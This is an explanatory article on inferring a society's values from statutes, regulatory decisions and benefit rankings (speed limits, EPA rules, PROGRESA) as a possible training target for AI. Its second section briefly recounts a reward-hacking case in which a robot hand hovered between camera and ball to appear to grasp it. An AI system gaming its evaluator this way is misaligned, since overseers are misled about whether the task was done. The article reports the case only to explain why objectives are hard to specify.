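# Inferring a society's values from its laws and institutional decisions, as a target for training AI

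## What it means to infer values from institutional records

Inferring a society's values from its institutional records is a proposed way of deciding what artificial intelligence (AI) systems should pursue. An institutional record is the documented output of a public body, such as a statute, a judgment, a tax schedule, a budget, a permit, or a list of who qualifies for a benefit. Many of these records document a choice between competing concerns, such as safety and speed, or the incomes of the rich and those of the poor. The proposal is to infer the objectives that would explain these choices, and then train AI systems on the result.

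To train a system, developers score its outputs and adjust it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The training target is the objective or standard behind the scores, and a good one is hard to write by hand. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) recounts how researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball while a human evaluator judged its attempts through a camera. The hand ended up hovering between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward. In value learning, the system learns what to pursue from evidence about human values instead of from a hand-written goal.

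Evidence of what people value includes stated preferences, which people report when asked, as in a survey, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people chose and what they passed over. A commuter who pays a toll to save twenty minutes reveals that the time is worth at least the toll to her, even if she would say otherwise in a survey. Institutional records are mostly evidence of revealed preferences, although judgments and the preambles of statutes also contain stated reasons.

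Computer scientists make a similar inference in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial which actions score highest under a reward function, the rule that assigns each action its score. In the inverse version, the researcher observes an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function that the agent appears to maximise, though several functions may fit the same behaviour.

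Economists usually write a government's objective as a social welfare function, a rule that ranks states of a society by combining the well-being of its members. The simplest such rule adds everyone's well-being together. Others count a gain to the poor for more than a gain to the rich. A welfare weight measures how much a small gain to one person counts in a policy relative to the same gain to another. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) uses the convention that the weights average one across the population, so a weight of 0.5 on a high earner means the government is indifferent between giving that person a dollar and spreading fifty cents evenly over everybody.

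### Where the proposal comes from

The economic half of the idea grew out of a problem in evaluating tax policy. To say whether a tax reform makes a country better off, an economist must first decide how much a dollar matters to different people, which Lockwood and Weinzierl describe as acting as a moral philosopher. Economists usually assume that policy should maximise total well-being and that an extra dollar adds less to it the richer the recipient. Lockwood and Weinzierl describe an alternative, which is to take "normative cues" from the policies a society has actually adopted, turning a moral question into an empirical one. In the inverse-optimum method, the researcher assumes that an existing tax schedule is optimal and solves for the welfare weights that would make it so. Economists have done this for France, the Netherlands, the United States and various other European countries.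 Lockwood and Weinzierl applied the method to American taxes from 1979 to 2010 and warned that it was less straightforward than they had hoped.

Taxes are only one possible record. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) start from a list of who received help under PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, and ask whether the programme prioritised some people because they stood to benefit more or because the policy favoured them.

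The legal half comes from John Nay, who first circulated *Law Informs Code* in 2022 as a fellow at Stanford University's centre for legal informatics and now heads a company, Norm Ai. He argues that nobody can list in advance how desirable every action would be in every situation. Lawmakers, he says, have long faced the same problem, so they write general standards, and courts and officials work out what the standards require as cases come up. Nay sees the accumulated statutes, regulations and judgments as a knowledge base of values that a democratic process has endorsed. The usual alternatives are surveys, crowdworkers' labels for "ethical" situations and the beliefs of AI developers, but he objects that none of them has an authoritative way of combining many people's views into one.

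Nay grants that law partly reflects who has held power, but defends it as the most legitimate source available. He may also have become slightly less confident in its accuracy. In 2023 he called public law "a high-fidelity lens" on human values, but when he restated the argument in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (Nay, 2025), he called it just "a lens". In a note there, he concedes that law does not contain all of citizens' moral views and that AI systems will need some further source of ethics where the law is silent or prejudiced.

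Each half covers only part of the proposal. The economists recover explicit numbers from policy, but they want them for judging policies, not for training AI. Nay wants to shape AI systems, but mainly by having them learn from legal texts, and he does not solve for the weights behind a tax schedule. Both believe that a society's official decisions contain usable information about what it values.

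### Three uses of law in AI design

An AI system can be designed to use a speed limit of 65 miles per hour in quite different ways. The most familiar is to treat it as a rule to obey, so a self-driving car stays at or below 65. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) says earlier commentators saw law this way, as a constraint imposed from above to identify violations, much as an umpire calls fouls.

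Developers could also adapt lawyers' methods of interpretation, such as reasoning from precedent, for a system that has to follow written instructions in new circumstances. Lawyers have long practice in applying general rules to cases the drafters did not foresee. Even a rule as simple as a speed limit leaves room for interpretation. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce speed limits. Their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations for the same driving data.

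The proposal depends on a third use of law, as evidence of a society's values. A researcher tries to infer from the choice of a speed limit of 65 rather than 55 how much risk of death a society was willing to accept in exchange for faster travel. A system that learns values from a rule, instead of only obeying it, will also apply those values in situations that no rule covers, so any mistake in the inference will affect its behavior there.

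This use is at the edge of legal alignment, a research field that brings legal rules, methods and concepts into the design of AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys the field and divides it into compliance with legal rules, the borrowing of interpretive methods, and the use of legal concepts as a structural blueprint. For example, developers might model an AI assistant's duty to its user on the duty of loyalty that a trustee owes to a beneficiary. The paper has no separate category for law as evidence of values, but it comes close to the idea when it describes legal rules as a society's best attempt to settle its disagreements and turn them into concrete directives.

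### A worked example: the 65 mph limit

In 1974 the United States Congress imposed a national maximum speed of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 mph, but only on rural interstate highways, and forty states did so at once. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) treated each state's decision to raise its limit as a choice to accept more deaths in exchange for shorter travel times. They wanted to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money against small risks of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $150 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they value one statistical life at $1.5 million.

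It was hard to estimate how many deaths the extra speed had caused. A simple comparison shows almost no relation between speed and deaths, presumably because drivers slow down on dangerous roads. Ashenfelter and Greenstone therefore used the change in the law as their source of variation in speed. In the 21 adopting states with complete data, they compared rural interstates with urban interstates and other rural main roads, where the limit could not rise. They also made comparisons with roads in the seven states that had kept the 55 mph limit. They estimated that the new limit raised speeds by about 4 per cent, or 2.5 mph, and fatality rates by roughly 35 per cent.

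Their companion paper, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, contains the figures needed to follow the calculation. From 1982 to 1986, drivers on rural interstates in the adopting states spent 6.122 billion hours on the road and 5,187 people died, which is about 1.18 million hours of travel for each death. The two economists found that a 1 per cent rise in deaths went with a fall in travel time of 0.099 or 0.113 per cent, depending on which roads they included. Multiplying 1.18 million by those fractions gives between 117,000 and 133,000 hours saved for each additional death. The main study puts the figure at about 125,000 hours. The average wage in the adopting states was $12.33 an hour in 1997 dollars, so that

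125,000 hours × $12.33 per hour ≈ $1.54 million per additional death,

with a sampling error of about a third of that sum.

A state that accepts an additional death in return for $1.54 million of saved time reveals that its decision-makers value a life at no more than that, because they raise the speed limit only if the time saved per additional death is worth more than the value they place on a life. The decision doesn't reveal how much less they value it, just as buying a coat for $100 reveals that the coat is worth at least $100 to the buyer, but not how much more. In the working paper of the same title, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002) tried to estimate the value decision-makers place on a life, using the differences between states that adopted the limit and states that did not. Most of their estimates fell below $1.54 million, but all were very imprecise.

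The estimates of *V* for individual states are even less informative. They range from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and only three of the 21 rest on a statistically significant relation between deaths and travel time. Ashenfelter and Greenstone could not reject the hypothesis that this relation was the same in every state and that all the variation in the estimates was noise.

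### Four premises

Anyone who wants to go from a road sign to a training target has to accept four premises.

The institution must act as if it pursued one stable objective. For the speed limit, this means that each legislature had a single rate at which it would trade lives against hours, and voted as one person with that rate would have. A legislature's members may have backed the higher limit for different reasons, but the model allows only one *V*\* per state. Stability means that the same rate should also account for the state's other decisions, such as those about crash barriers or later speed limits. By the end of 1997, after Congress had repealed the national maximum, sixteen states had raised the limit on their rural interstates to 70 mph, ten had raised it to 75, and Montana had no daytime limit at all. Each further increase again traded deaths for time, so the rate that explains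 a state's 1987 vote has to explain these decisions too.

An observer must also be able to recover the objective from the record. The statute contains little more than a speed limit. Ashenfelter and Greenstone had to get the hours, the deaths and the wage from other sources, and to assume that legislators knew how many lives a higher limit would cost, which they support by citing a widely circulated 1984 National Research Council report. Their estimate depends on these additions. If legislators valued an hour on the road at half the wage, the ceiling drops to about $0.77 million, with no change in the law or in the number of deaths. The observer also has to know which considerations legislators had in mind. The 55 mph limit of 1974 would look like a judgment about safety to someone who did not know that Congress was trying to save petrol.

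The objective must also belong to the society, not only to the people in power. Ashenfelter and Greenstone explicitly assume that the decisions to adopt the higher limit reflect the preferences of a driver and voter near the middle of the range. They quote an Indiana transport report that describes speed limits as a balance between "societal goals of safety and mobility", and they note that no state reversed its decision. The Australian economist John Quiggin wrote in a 2004 blog post, *More research on speeding and road deaths*, that their research implied values of $1.2 million to $3.2 million, which were lower than most estimates based on stated willingness to accept risk, the extra pay in dangerous jobs, or the cost of medical procedures that people generally accept. The premise therefore requires assuming that the public shares the dollar value implied by the legislatures' decisions,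 despite this gap.

The last premise is that an AI system should adopt the objective. Suppose that a highway agency trains a system to choose between road projects and sets the price of a life at $1.54 million. The system will reject a crash barrier that costs $2 million for each death it prevents. The other premises are factual claims about American states in 1987, and a person could accept all of them and still think that the barrier should be built, because the legislatures were wrong or because their judgment is out of date. Nay defers to law because of its democratic origin, but even he uses public law mostly as a guide to what AI systems should generally not do, whereas a price on life would determine which roads the agency makes safer.

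## Revealed preference applied to public agencies

Revealed preference theory starts from a consistency condition. A person who chooses A when B is available must not choose B on another occasion when A is available. Suppose a shopper takes an apple instead of a pear on Monday, then a pear instead of an apple on Tuesday, with the same prices and money both days. No fixed ranking that places one fruit above the other fits both choices, so an observer cannot say which she prefers.

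The condition is harder to apply to a public agency. The shopper chooses between apples and pears every week, but a highway agency chooses a particular freeway's route only once. If the condition is taken literally, an observer could hardly ever show that an agency violated it, because the same two routes never come up again. The observer therefore has to describe each project by features that recur, such as its cost and the lives it saves, and check whether the agency traded them off at the same rate every time. This test is more demanding, and its result depends on which features the observer lists. If two projects differ in a way that mattered to the agency but isn't on the list, a consistent agency will look inconsistent. The observer also needs to know which projects the agency turned down, and many records contain only the one it approved.

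American rules on asbestos contain a clear violation. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced plans to ban asbestos in 39 products. *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) collects the agency's own estimates, available for 31 of the products, of what each ban would cost and how many cancer cases it would prevent. The EPA banned asbestos in automatic transmission components, at a cost of $500 million per cancer case avoided. It did not ban asbestos packing, which would have cost only $43 million per case. If money and cancer cases were all that mattered, no single price on a cancer case could explain both decisions.

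The sums involved were tiny, however. The ban on transmission components cost $200,000 in total and prevented an estimated 0.0004 cases, and officials may not have thought it worth a separate argument. A rule of imposing every ban that cost less than $49 million per case prevented would mispredict the agency's decision on only four of the 31 products. Economists use a method that tolerates some exceptions, so that they don't have to discard the whole inference because of four.

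### McFadden's method

The economist Daniel McFadden set out such a method in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (McFadden, 1975). It uses an organisation's decisions to infer a rule that the organisation behaves as if it were following, whether or not anyone there has the rule in mind. He used the method to study how the California Division of Highways selected freeway routes, and presented the empirical evidence in a second paper with the same main title (McFadden, 1976).

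The researcher first lists the options that the agency had in each decision, including those it rejected. She then gives each option a score, which is the sum of its costs and benefits, each multiplied by a weight that is still unknown. To this she adds a random term, which stands for everything that influenced the agency and that she has not measured. The agency picks the option with the highest total. Because of the random term, a better score makes an option more likely to win but does not guarantee it. In the most common version of the method, the probability that the agency picks option *i* is

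P(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ),

where *V*ᵢ is the score of option *i* and the sum runs over all the options. Finally, the researcher searches for the weights under which the agency's actual choices would have been most probable. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which the agency traded one thing for the other.

Van Houtven and Cropper used this version on the EPA's limits for toxic air pollutants. In 1982, for example, the agency considered three options for benzene leaking from existing plants:

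| Option | Cancer cases per year | Cost per year (1989 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.45 | 0 |
| Moderate rule (chosen) | 0.14 | $0.68 million |
| Strict rule | 0.126 | $6.32 million |

The agency accepted a cost of $0.68 million to prevent 0.31 cases a year, or $2.2 million per case, but refused to spend another $5.64 million to prevent a further 0.014 cases, or about $400 million per case. The votes to raise the speed limit to 65 mph gave only a ceiling on the value of a life. This choice also gives a floor, because the agency rejected a laxer option as well as a stricter one.

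The range from $2.2 million to $400 million is too wide to be of much use, but combining many decisions narrows it. From 40 sources of air pollution, Van Houtven and Cropper estimated a weight of 21.64 on each cancer case prevented per year and, for decisions before 1987, a weight of −1.33 on each million dollars of annual cost. Dividing the first weight by the size of the second gives about $16 million per case. With these weights, the moderate benzene rule scores 21.64 × 0.31 − 1.33 × 0.68 ≈ 5.8, the strict rule scores about −1.4 and doing nothing scores zero. The formula gives the moderate rule a probability of more than 99 per cent of being chosen.

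The method can also test hypotheses about how an agency decides. McFadden tested what form of cost-benefit calculation the Division of Highways used, how it valued the indirect benefits and costs of a route, and whether political factors influenced its decisions. A researcher can test for political influence by adding a measure of it to the score and checking whether that measure's weight differs from zero.

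The result of such a test can be hard to interpret. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) included in its model whether interest groups had sent the EPA comments on a proposed decision. Comments from environmental groups made a ban more likely and comments from growers made it less likely, even after accounting for the measured risks and benefits. But environmental groups commented more often on pesticides that endangered marine life, and growers commented more often when they stood to lose more money. Some of what looks like lobbying power may therefore be the agency's response to real dangers and losses that the model measured badly.

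### Votes and income in California's high-speed rail plan

In November 2008, 52.6 per cent of California's voters approved nearly $10 billion in bonds to start funding a high-speed railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles, with later branches to Sacramento and San Diego. The planners had worked on the design for years, knowing it would go to a public vote. In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how much economic benefit the planners had given up to win votes. The numbers here come from the July 2024 revision.

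The planners could place up to 24 stations anywhere along the line, so nobody could list all the options. Fajgelbaum and colleagues instead took the planned network and moved one station at a time to a place without one, hundreds of times over. They assumed that the planned network was the best one by the planners' own standards. No altered network could then score higher, which gives an inequality for each alteration:

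change in income + λ × change in votes ≤ 0.

λ is the amount of income that the planners would give up for one more percentage point of votes. Suppose that moving a station would have raised incomes by 0.2 per cent but lost one point of votes. The planners left the station where it was, so a point of votes must have been worth at least 0.2 per cent of income to them. If they also left out a move that would have gained a point of votes but lowered incomes by 1 per cent, a point was worth at most 1 per cent. One alteration in the study moves the downtown Los Angeles station towards Anaheim, in Orange County. This lowers total income gains and raises votes, so it helps to set the upper limit. Since planners can misjudge the effects of any one move, the economists averaged the inequalities over groups of similar moves.

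To use the inequalities, the researchers had to predict how each network would affect incomes and votes. For incomes, they built a model of commuting, business trips and leisure travel among 7,866 census tracts, small areas that the census uses. They then compared the predicted gain in each tract with its vote in the referendum, controlling for party support, education, votes on related ballot measures and distance to the nearest station.

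Planners might have put stations near people who already liked the project, which would make the income gains appear to sway more votes than they did. To correct for this, the economists used the gains that each tract would have received from stations placed at random along routes that engineers had earlier judged feasible. In the median tract, an additional income gain of 0.03 to 0.10 percentage points won one more percentage point of the vote.

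Researchers can distinguish a planner who wants votes from one who wants income only because the same income gain wins more votes in some areas than in others. An area that already supports the railway has few people left to persuade. In the study's voting model, the effect of a small income gain on the vote is proportional to *v*(1 − *v*), where *v* is the share of voters in favour. That product is 0.25 in an evenly divided tract and 0.09 in a tract where 90 per cent are in favour, so the same gain wins almost three times as many votes in the divided tract. A planner who cared only about total income would ignore this difference, but one who also wanted votes would favour the divided tract.

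Fajgelbaum and colleagues concluded that the planners valued votes highly. The planners would have given up income gains of 0.89 per cent for one more percentage point of votes if they believed the 2008 cost projections, or 0.14 per cent if they expected costs closer to the more pessimistic 2022 projections. They also seem to have given more weight to areas with more college graduates.

A planner indifferent to votes would have moved stations from suburban sites, such as Palmdale, Burbank and San Jose, to the dense centres of the big cities, where most people would have voted yes anyway. This would have raised the railway's gross economic benefits by 15 per cent under the 2008 projections and 25 per cent under those of 2022. The planner would probably still have kept the line in the Central Valley, slightly preferring it to the more direct route along Interstate 5, although the economists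 had to infer a construction cost for the latter.

Votes may not have been the planners' real motive. According to the same model, the vote-blind network would have reduced the statewide yes vote by only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points. If the planners were seeking votes, they gave up a substantial part of the railway's benefits for almost none. The estimated value they placed on a vote is high because they seem to have got so little in return. Fajgelbaum and colleagues say the main shortcoming of their method is that it cannot allow for unmeasured differences between sites, such as construction costs. If stations are more expensive to build in dense city centres, planners who avoided those sites to save money would look as if they were trying to win votes.

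The size of the effect is also unsettled. In a May 2024 version of their paper, Fajgelbaum and colleagues reported that the vote-blind network would double the economic gains. Two months later, after revising the model, they put the increase at 15 to 25 per cent.

### The price of a life in regulation

Rules that protect people from cancer allow a more direct test of consistency, because the EPA has estimated costs and cancer cases for hundreds of them. Between 1975 and 1989, the agency reviewed 19 cancer-causing pesticide ingredients used on food. It decided separately for each crop, making 245 decisions in all, and banned 96 of the uses. American law required it to weigh the risks of each use against the benefits.

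Cropper and colleagues found that the EPA weighed cancer risks against losses to growers when deciding whether to ban a pesticide. A higher cancer risk for applicators, the workers who spread the pesticide, made a ban more likely, and an additional $1 million in losses to growers reduced the probability of a ban by about one percentage point. The estimated weights imply that the EPA was willing to impose costs of $35 million to prevent one cancer case among applicators, almost 600 times the $60,000 it was willing to impose to prevent one among people who ate the food.

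Neither number is precise. The applicator figure has a standard error of $14 million to $21 million, depending on the version of the model, and the risk to consumers had a statistically significant effect in only one of the three versions. Saying that the economists could hardly detect any weight on consumers is safer than quoting $60,000 as a price.

Van Houtven and Cropper later reanalysed the pesticide decisions and compared them with those on asbestos and air pollution. Their estimates vary widely within a single agency:

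| EPA decisions | Implied value per cancer case avoided (1989 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Pesticides, cases among applicators | $52 million |
| Pesticides, cases among consumers | below $100,000 |
| Asbestos products, all cases | $49 million |
| Asbestos products, cases among workers | $71 million |
| Asbestos products, other cases | $34 million |
| Toxic air pollutants, before the 1987 court ruling | $16 million |
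| Toxic air pollutants, after the 1987 court ruling | $194 million |

The difference between workers and other people in the asbestos decisions may be due to chance, but a court ruling caused the change in the air pollution decisions. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to set limits on toxic pollutants that left "an ample margin of safety", without considering costs, but the agency considered them anyway. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that it could do so only after it had brought the risk down to an acceptable level, and the implied value rose about twelvefold. Van Houtven and Cropper's single estimate for the whole period, $153 million, doesn't fit the years before the ruling or the years after it.

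Before the ruling, the air pollution decisions were consistent. Van Houtven and Cropper list the costs and cancer cases for ten of them. The most the agency accepted was about $14 million per cancer case avoided, for vinyl chloride in 1975. The cheapest reduction it rejected, at secondary lead plants in 1986, would have cost about $70 million per case. Any single price between these two figures can explain all ten decisions.

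Other institutions could still reject a consistent price. A different appeals court overturned the asbestos ban, partly because its costs were too high for its benefits and partly because the EPA had discounted future costs but not future cancer cases. If all the cases had been ten years away and the agency had discounted them at the same 3 per cent rate, the implied value would have been $65 million instead of $49 million. The $49 million is therefore evidence of a price the EPA would accept but the court would not.

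### Incoherence or missing values

A spread this wide could mean that the agency's decisions were incoherent. If one rule costs $100 million per cancer case avoided and another costs $1 million, moving money from the first to the second would prevent more cases for the same expense. Cropper and colleagues raise this possibility but note that the spread may be rational if people care more about some kinds of risk, or if some rules save more years of life per person. In that case, a model that counts only cases and dollars would omit values that the agency was right to consider.

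Voluntariness does not explain why the economists found a higher value for applicators than for consumers. People often object more to risks they did not choose. Applicators take a job that may pay extra for its dangers, while shoppers cannot see the residue on an apple, so consumers should have received the higher value. Dread of cancer does not explain the difference either, because all of these figures are for cancer. It might explain part of the gap between them and the roughly $5 million per life that economists infer from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Van Houtven and Cropper doubt that the involuntary nature of the risk could account for the remaining $44 million in the asbestos decisions.

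A more promising explanation is that the EPA cared about how much risk fell on any one person. An applicator's risk was on average about 15 times a consumer's. *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation*, in *Resources* magazine, reports that the EPA's highest estimate was a one-in-ten risk of cancer from ethylene dibromide, for workers who used it for spot fumigation. Applicators are also few enough to be identifiable, and Cropper and colleagues compare them to the proverbial baby in the well, whom people will spend far more to rescue than an anonymous person.

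The air pollution decisions support this explanation. Van Houtven and Cropper refined their model so that the weight on costs could change after 1987 only where the most exposed person had a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000. The refined model predicted 91 per cent of decisions correctly, up from 82 per cent. The implied value of avoiding a cancer case was $217 million where someone faced such a high risk after the ruling, and $15 million otherwise.

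Still, concern for the most exposed people cannot explain all of the EPA's decisions. In 1990 the agency chose a rule for benzene waste that cost about $179 million per case avoided. A year earlier, it had rejected a stricter rule for underground uranium mines that would have prevented further cases for only $2.7 million each. The stricter rule would also have cut the most exposed person's risk to 1 in 10,000, from 3 in 10,000 under the rule the EPA chose. An agency especially worried about highly exposed people should have been eager to adopt it. The EPA may have considered something else, but an observer who adds a new value every time a decision doesn't fit can make any agency look consistent.

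The low value inferred for consumers may reflect officials' doubts about the EPA's risk estimates. The agency usually calculated dietary risks by assuming that farmers treated every acre of a crop and that the food carried the maximum legal residue. On these assumptions, it estimated that macadamia nuts sprayed with the fungicide benomyl caused 200 cancer cases a year, although most of the residue disappears before anyone eats the nuts. Both studies suggest that officials discounted such estimates. If officials thought the dietary estimates were about 600 times too high, they could have valued consumers and applicators equally and still made the same decisions. An AI system trained on the inferred weights would then learn to undervalue consumers because the EPA had overestimated their risk.

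*An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, a University of Maryland study supervised by Cropper, examined 2,722 uses of older pesticides that the EPA later reviewed again under a newer law, the Food Quality Protection Act. Unlike in the earlier decisions, dietary risks influenced what the agency did to reduce people's exposure. Officials may have come to trust the risk estimates more, or the new law may have required them to give consumers more weight.

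## Welfare weights recovered from who receives a benefit

The EPA estimated how many cancer cases each of its rules would prevent, so researchers could compare the expected gain with the agency's decision. Programmes that hand out a benefit rarely keep such estimates. Their records show who got priority, but not how much each person stood to gain. A group may get priority because the benefit helps it more, because officials value its well-being more, or both.

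An AI system that learned from records of who receives a benefit would need to know whether a group was given priority because it gains more from the benefit or because its welfare is valued more. Suppose a cash programme puts rural families first because cash helps them more. A system that wrongly concluded that rural families matter more would also put them first for a vaccine that protects everyone equally well.

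### A favoured group with a lower weight

Imagine a programme that ranks six households from two villages, Hill and Valley. An observer knows how much each household would gain, in some common unit of well-being:

| Place in the ranking | Village | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hill | 30 |
| 2 | Hill | 25 |
| 3 | Valley | 18 |
| 4 | Hill | 20 |
| 5 | Valley | 15 |
| 6 | Valley | 12 |

The programme places a Valley household that gains 18 ahead of a Hill household that gains 20. If it served the largest gains first, Hill households would take the first three places. They still take three of the first four, which makes the programme seem to favour Hill, but they also gain more.

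Suppose the programme ranks households by their gain multiplied by a welfare weight, and everyone in a village has the same weight. If Valley's weight is 1 and Hill's is *w*, then 18 > 20*w*, because the third household ranks above the fourth, and 20*w* > 15, because the fourth ranks above the fifth. So *w* is between 0.75 and 0.9. Hill comes first in the ranking even though its households have the lower weight.

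If the programme has money for three households and publishes only the names of the recipients, an observer learns only that each recipient ranked above every household that missed out, and not the order within either group. The upper limit on *w* is still 0.9, but the lower limit falls to 0.6.

### Estimating the gains and the weights

In computer science, *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem. It proves that an algorithm can learn a policymaker's social welfare function from a manageable number of past judgments, even noisy ones. The proof assumes that the function belongs to a family called power means, which includes both average well-being and the well-being of the worst-off person. The algorithm also receives everybody's level of well-being as an input, so in a real programme somebody has to measure the gains first.

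Björkegren and colleagues could measure PROGRESA's effects because the Mexican government had introduced the programme as an experiment. PROGRESA gave poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they took their children to the doctor or sent them to school. In 1998 the government started payments in 320 randomly chosen villages and made another 186 wait until 2000. On average, the programme raised consumption per person by about 16 per cent and reduced illness by 0.165 days a month for each young child. It had almost no effect on the number of school days children missed.

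These averages hide large differences. *Heterogeneous Impacts in PROGRESA* (Djebbari and Smith, 2008) had already found strong evidence that the programme's effects varied between groups. Björkegren and colleagues used the experiment to predict how much each household would gain, based on characteristics such as its members' ages and sexes. They found that cash raised consumption most among indigenous households.

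They then assumed that the programme valued serving a household at

*w* × (*a* + *b*₁ × change in consumption + *b*₂ × change in sick days + *b*₃ × change in missed school days).

The welfare weight *w* depends on the household's income and size, and on the age, schooling and indigenous status of its head. Each *b* is the value of a change in one outcome. The constant *a* is the value of serving a household regardless of any change in the three outcomes, and the researchers set it at 1 to fix the scale. Consumption enters as a logarithm, so a 10 per cent rise counts equally for a rich household and a poor one.

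To find the weights, the researchers used the government's ranking of 7,767 households, each with at least one child under 6 and one aged 6 to 16. They applied McFadden's choice formula repeatedly, first to the top household against all the others, then to the second against the remaining households, and so on down the list. The estimates are the values of *w* and *b* that best fit the whole ranking.

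### The exclusion restriction

The calculation for Hill and Valley worked because households in the same village gained different amounts but had the same weight. To do the same with real data, Björkegren and colleagues must assume that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not its welfare weight. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

If anything that predicts a household's gain may also change its weight, the method cannot show whether a household ranks high because it would gain more or because the programme gives it more weight. A researcher could then explain any ranking by saying that the programme ignored gains and gave the most weight to the households it ranked highest, and the ranking could not disprove this.

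For PROGRESA, the researchers left fine details of a household's make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or men aged 55 and over, out of the welfare weights. Two households might have the same income, size and type of head, but cash helps one more because one includes a young woman and the other an elderly man. If the household that gains more usually ranks higher, the ranking responds to gains, and the strength of the pattern shows how much priority a given gain earns. The researchers can then calculate how much priority indigenous households would get from their larger gains alone, and they attribute the rest of the difference in priority to the welfare weight.

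The assumption may not hold, because the government ranked households by a poverty score that used information about household structure. Officials may have ranked some households higher because their make-up suggested poverty, and a researcher using this method would mistake that for a concern with gains. Björkegren and colleagues describe a similar danger. If a programme favours needy households in ways the researcher can't measure, and those households spend more of the grant on food, the programme will appear to value food consumption.

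A researcher who rejects the exclusion restriction has to assume some of the values and solve for the others. For example, she can assume that health was the programme's only goal and infer from that which households it favoured.

### What PROGRESA's ranking implies

The table compares each trait's effect on a household's place in the ranking with its effect on the implied welfare weight. The numbers are on a logarithmic scale, where a small value such as 0.1 means a difference of about 10 per cent.

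| Trait | Effect on priority | Effect on welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head | 0.606 | −0.174 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 |
| Each additional year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

Indigenous households ranked well above otherwise similar households, yet their implied weight is about 16 per cent lower. Suppose cash raises the logarithm of consumption by 0.25 in an indigenous household and by 0.10 in another, and nothing else differs. The estimate of *b*₁ is 6.07, so serving the indigenous household is worth 0.84 × (1 + 6.07 × 0.25) ≈ 2.1, against 1 + 6.07 × 0.10 ≈ 1.6 for the other. The indigenous household will probably rank higher despite its lower weight. If all households had equal weights, the effect of indigenous status on priority would have been 1.987 instead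 of 0.606.

For the other traits, the fact that some households gain more than others explains much less of the ranking. Each additional member raises a household's weight by about 11 per cent. Doubling a household's income lowers its weight by about 12 per cent, and a household whose head finished middle school has less than half the weight of one whose head did not. Björkegren and colleagues firmly reject the hypothesis that the programme weighted all households equally.

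The values of the outcomes need a different interpretation, because families decide how to use the cash. A family that has already divided its budget as it likes gains almost nothing from moving a peso from savings to food. If the programme's priorities followed the family's judgment, the extra cash would count as a benefit however the family used it, and every *b* would be zero. A nonzero *b* means that an outcome counts for more or less in the programme's priorities than it does for families, which economists call paternalism.

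The estimate of 6.07 for consumption implies that the programme valued consumption more than families did. If the programme had deferred to families on all three outcomes, estimates this far from zero would arise by chance less than once in a trillion times. But that probability holds only if the model is correct, and unmeasured neediness could also make the programme look paternalistic when it wasn't.

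The evidence on children is much weaker. The estimated value of a missed school day is −0.48, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.33 to −0.03, and the value of a sick day is −0.05, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.56. Björkegren and colleagues write that both intervals include zero, although in their table the one for schooling lies just below it. Health and schooling together account for less than 1 per cent of the programme's implied value, even though its official documents emphasised both. Cash barely changed school attendance on average, so schooling could contribute little to the total however much officials valued it. The small share therefore doesn't show that they were insincere.

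### Three versions of the result for indigenous households

The published claim about indigenous households is more cautious than an earlier one. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) wrote that the programme had given these households a lower weight, by 11.7 per cent. In 2025 they wrote only that the programme had not given them a higher weight, and that it was "if anything" lower. Yet their new estimate was further below zero than the old one, and its confidence interval, from −0.225 to −0.042, still excluded zero.

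The other tests in the 2025 paper are consistent with this caution. The weight on indigenous households became positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, and also when they used only the list of who was eligible instead of the full ranking. In both cases it was still smaller, relative to the weights on other traits, than the raw ranking would suggest. When they left consumption out of the model, the estimates came close to the raw ranking, because the model no longer accounted for the main way in which indigenous households gained more. The tests support the claim that larger gains explain much of the priority given to indigenous households, but not the claim that the programme valued those households less.

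The oldest version, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021), did not make even the first claim. It reported that indigenous households gained less than others and had a higher weight, though the weight was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That draft covered 13,438 households, including many without children of the relevant ages, and measured consumption in pesos. It estimated gains with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for groups on which a programme has different effects. Indigenous status had no importance for any of the three outcomes. A year later, with a smaller sample and consumption in logarithms, the same method ranked it as the most important predictor of gains in consumption.

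In all three versions, the ranking gave a higher weight to poorer households, but the versions differ on how much of the programme's value came from its effects. Simply serving a household accounted for 98 per cent of the value for the median household in the 2021 version, and about 55 per cent of the average value in the 2025 version.

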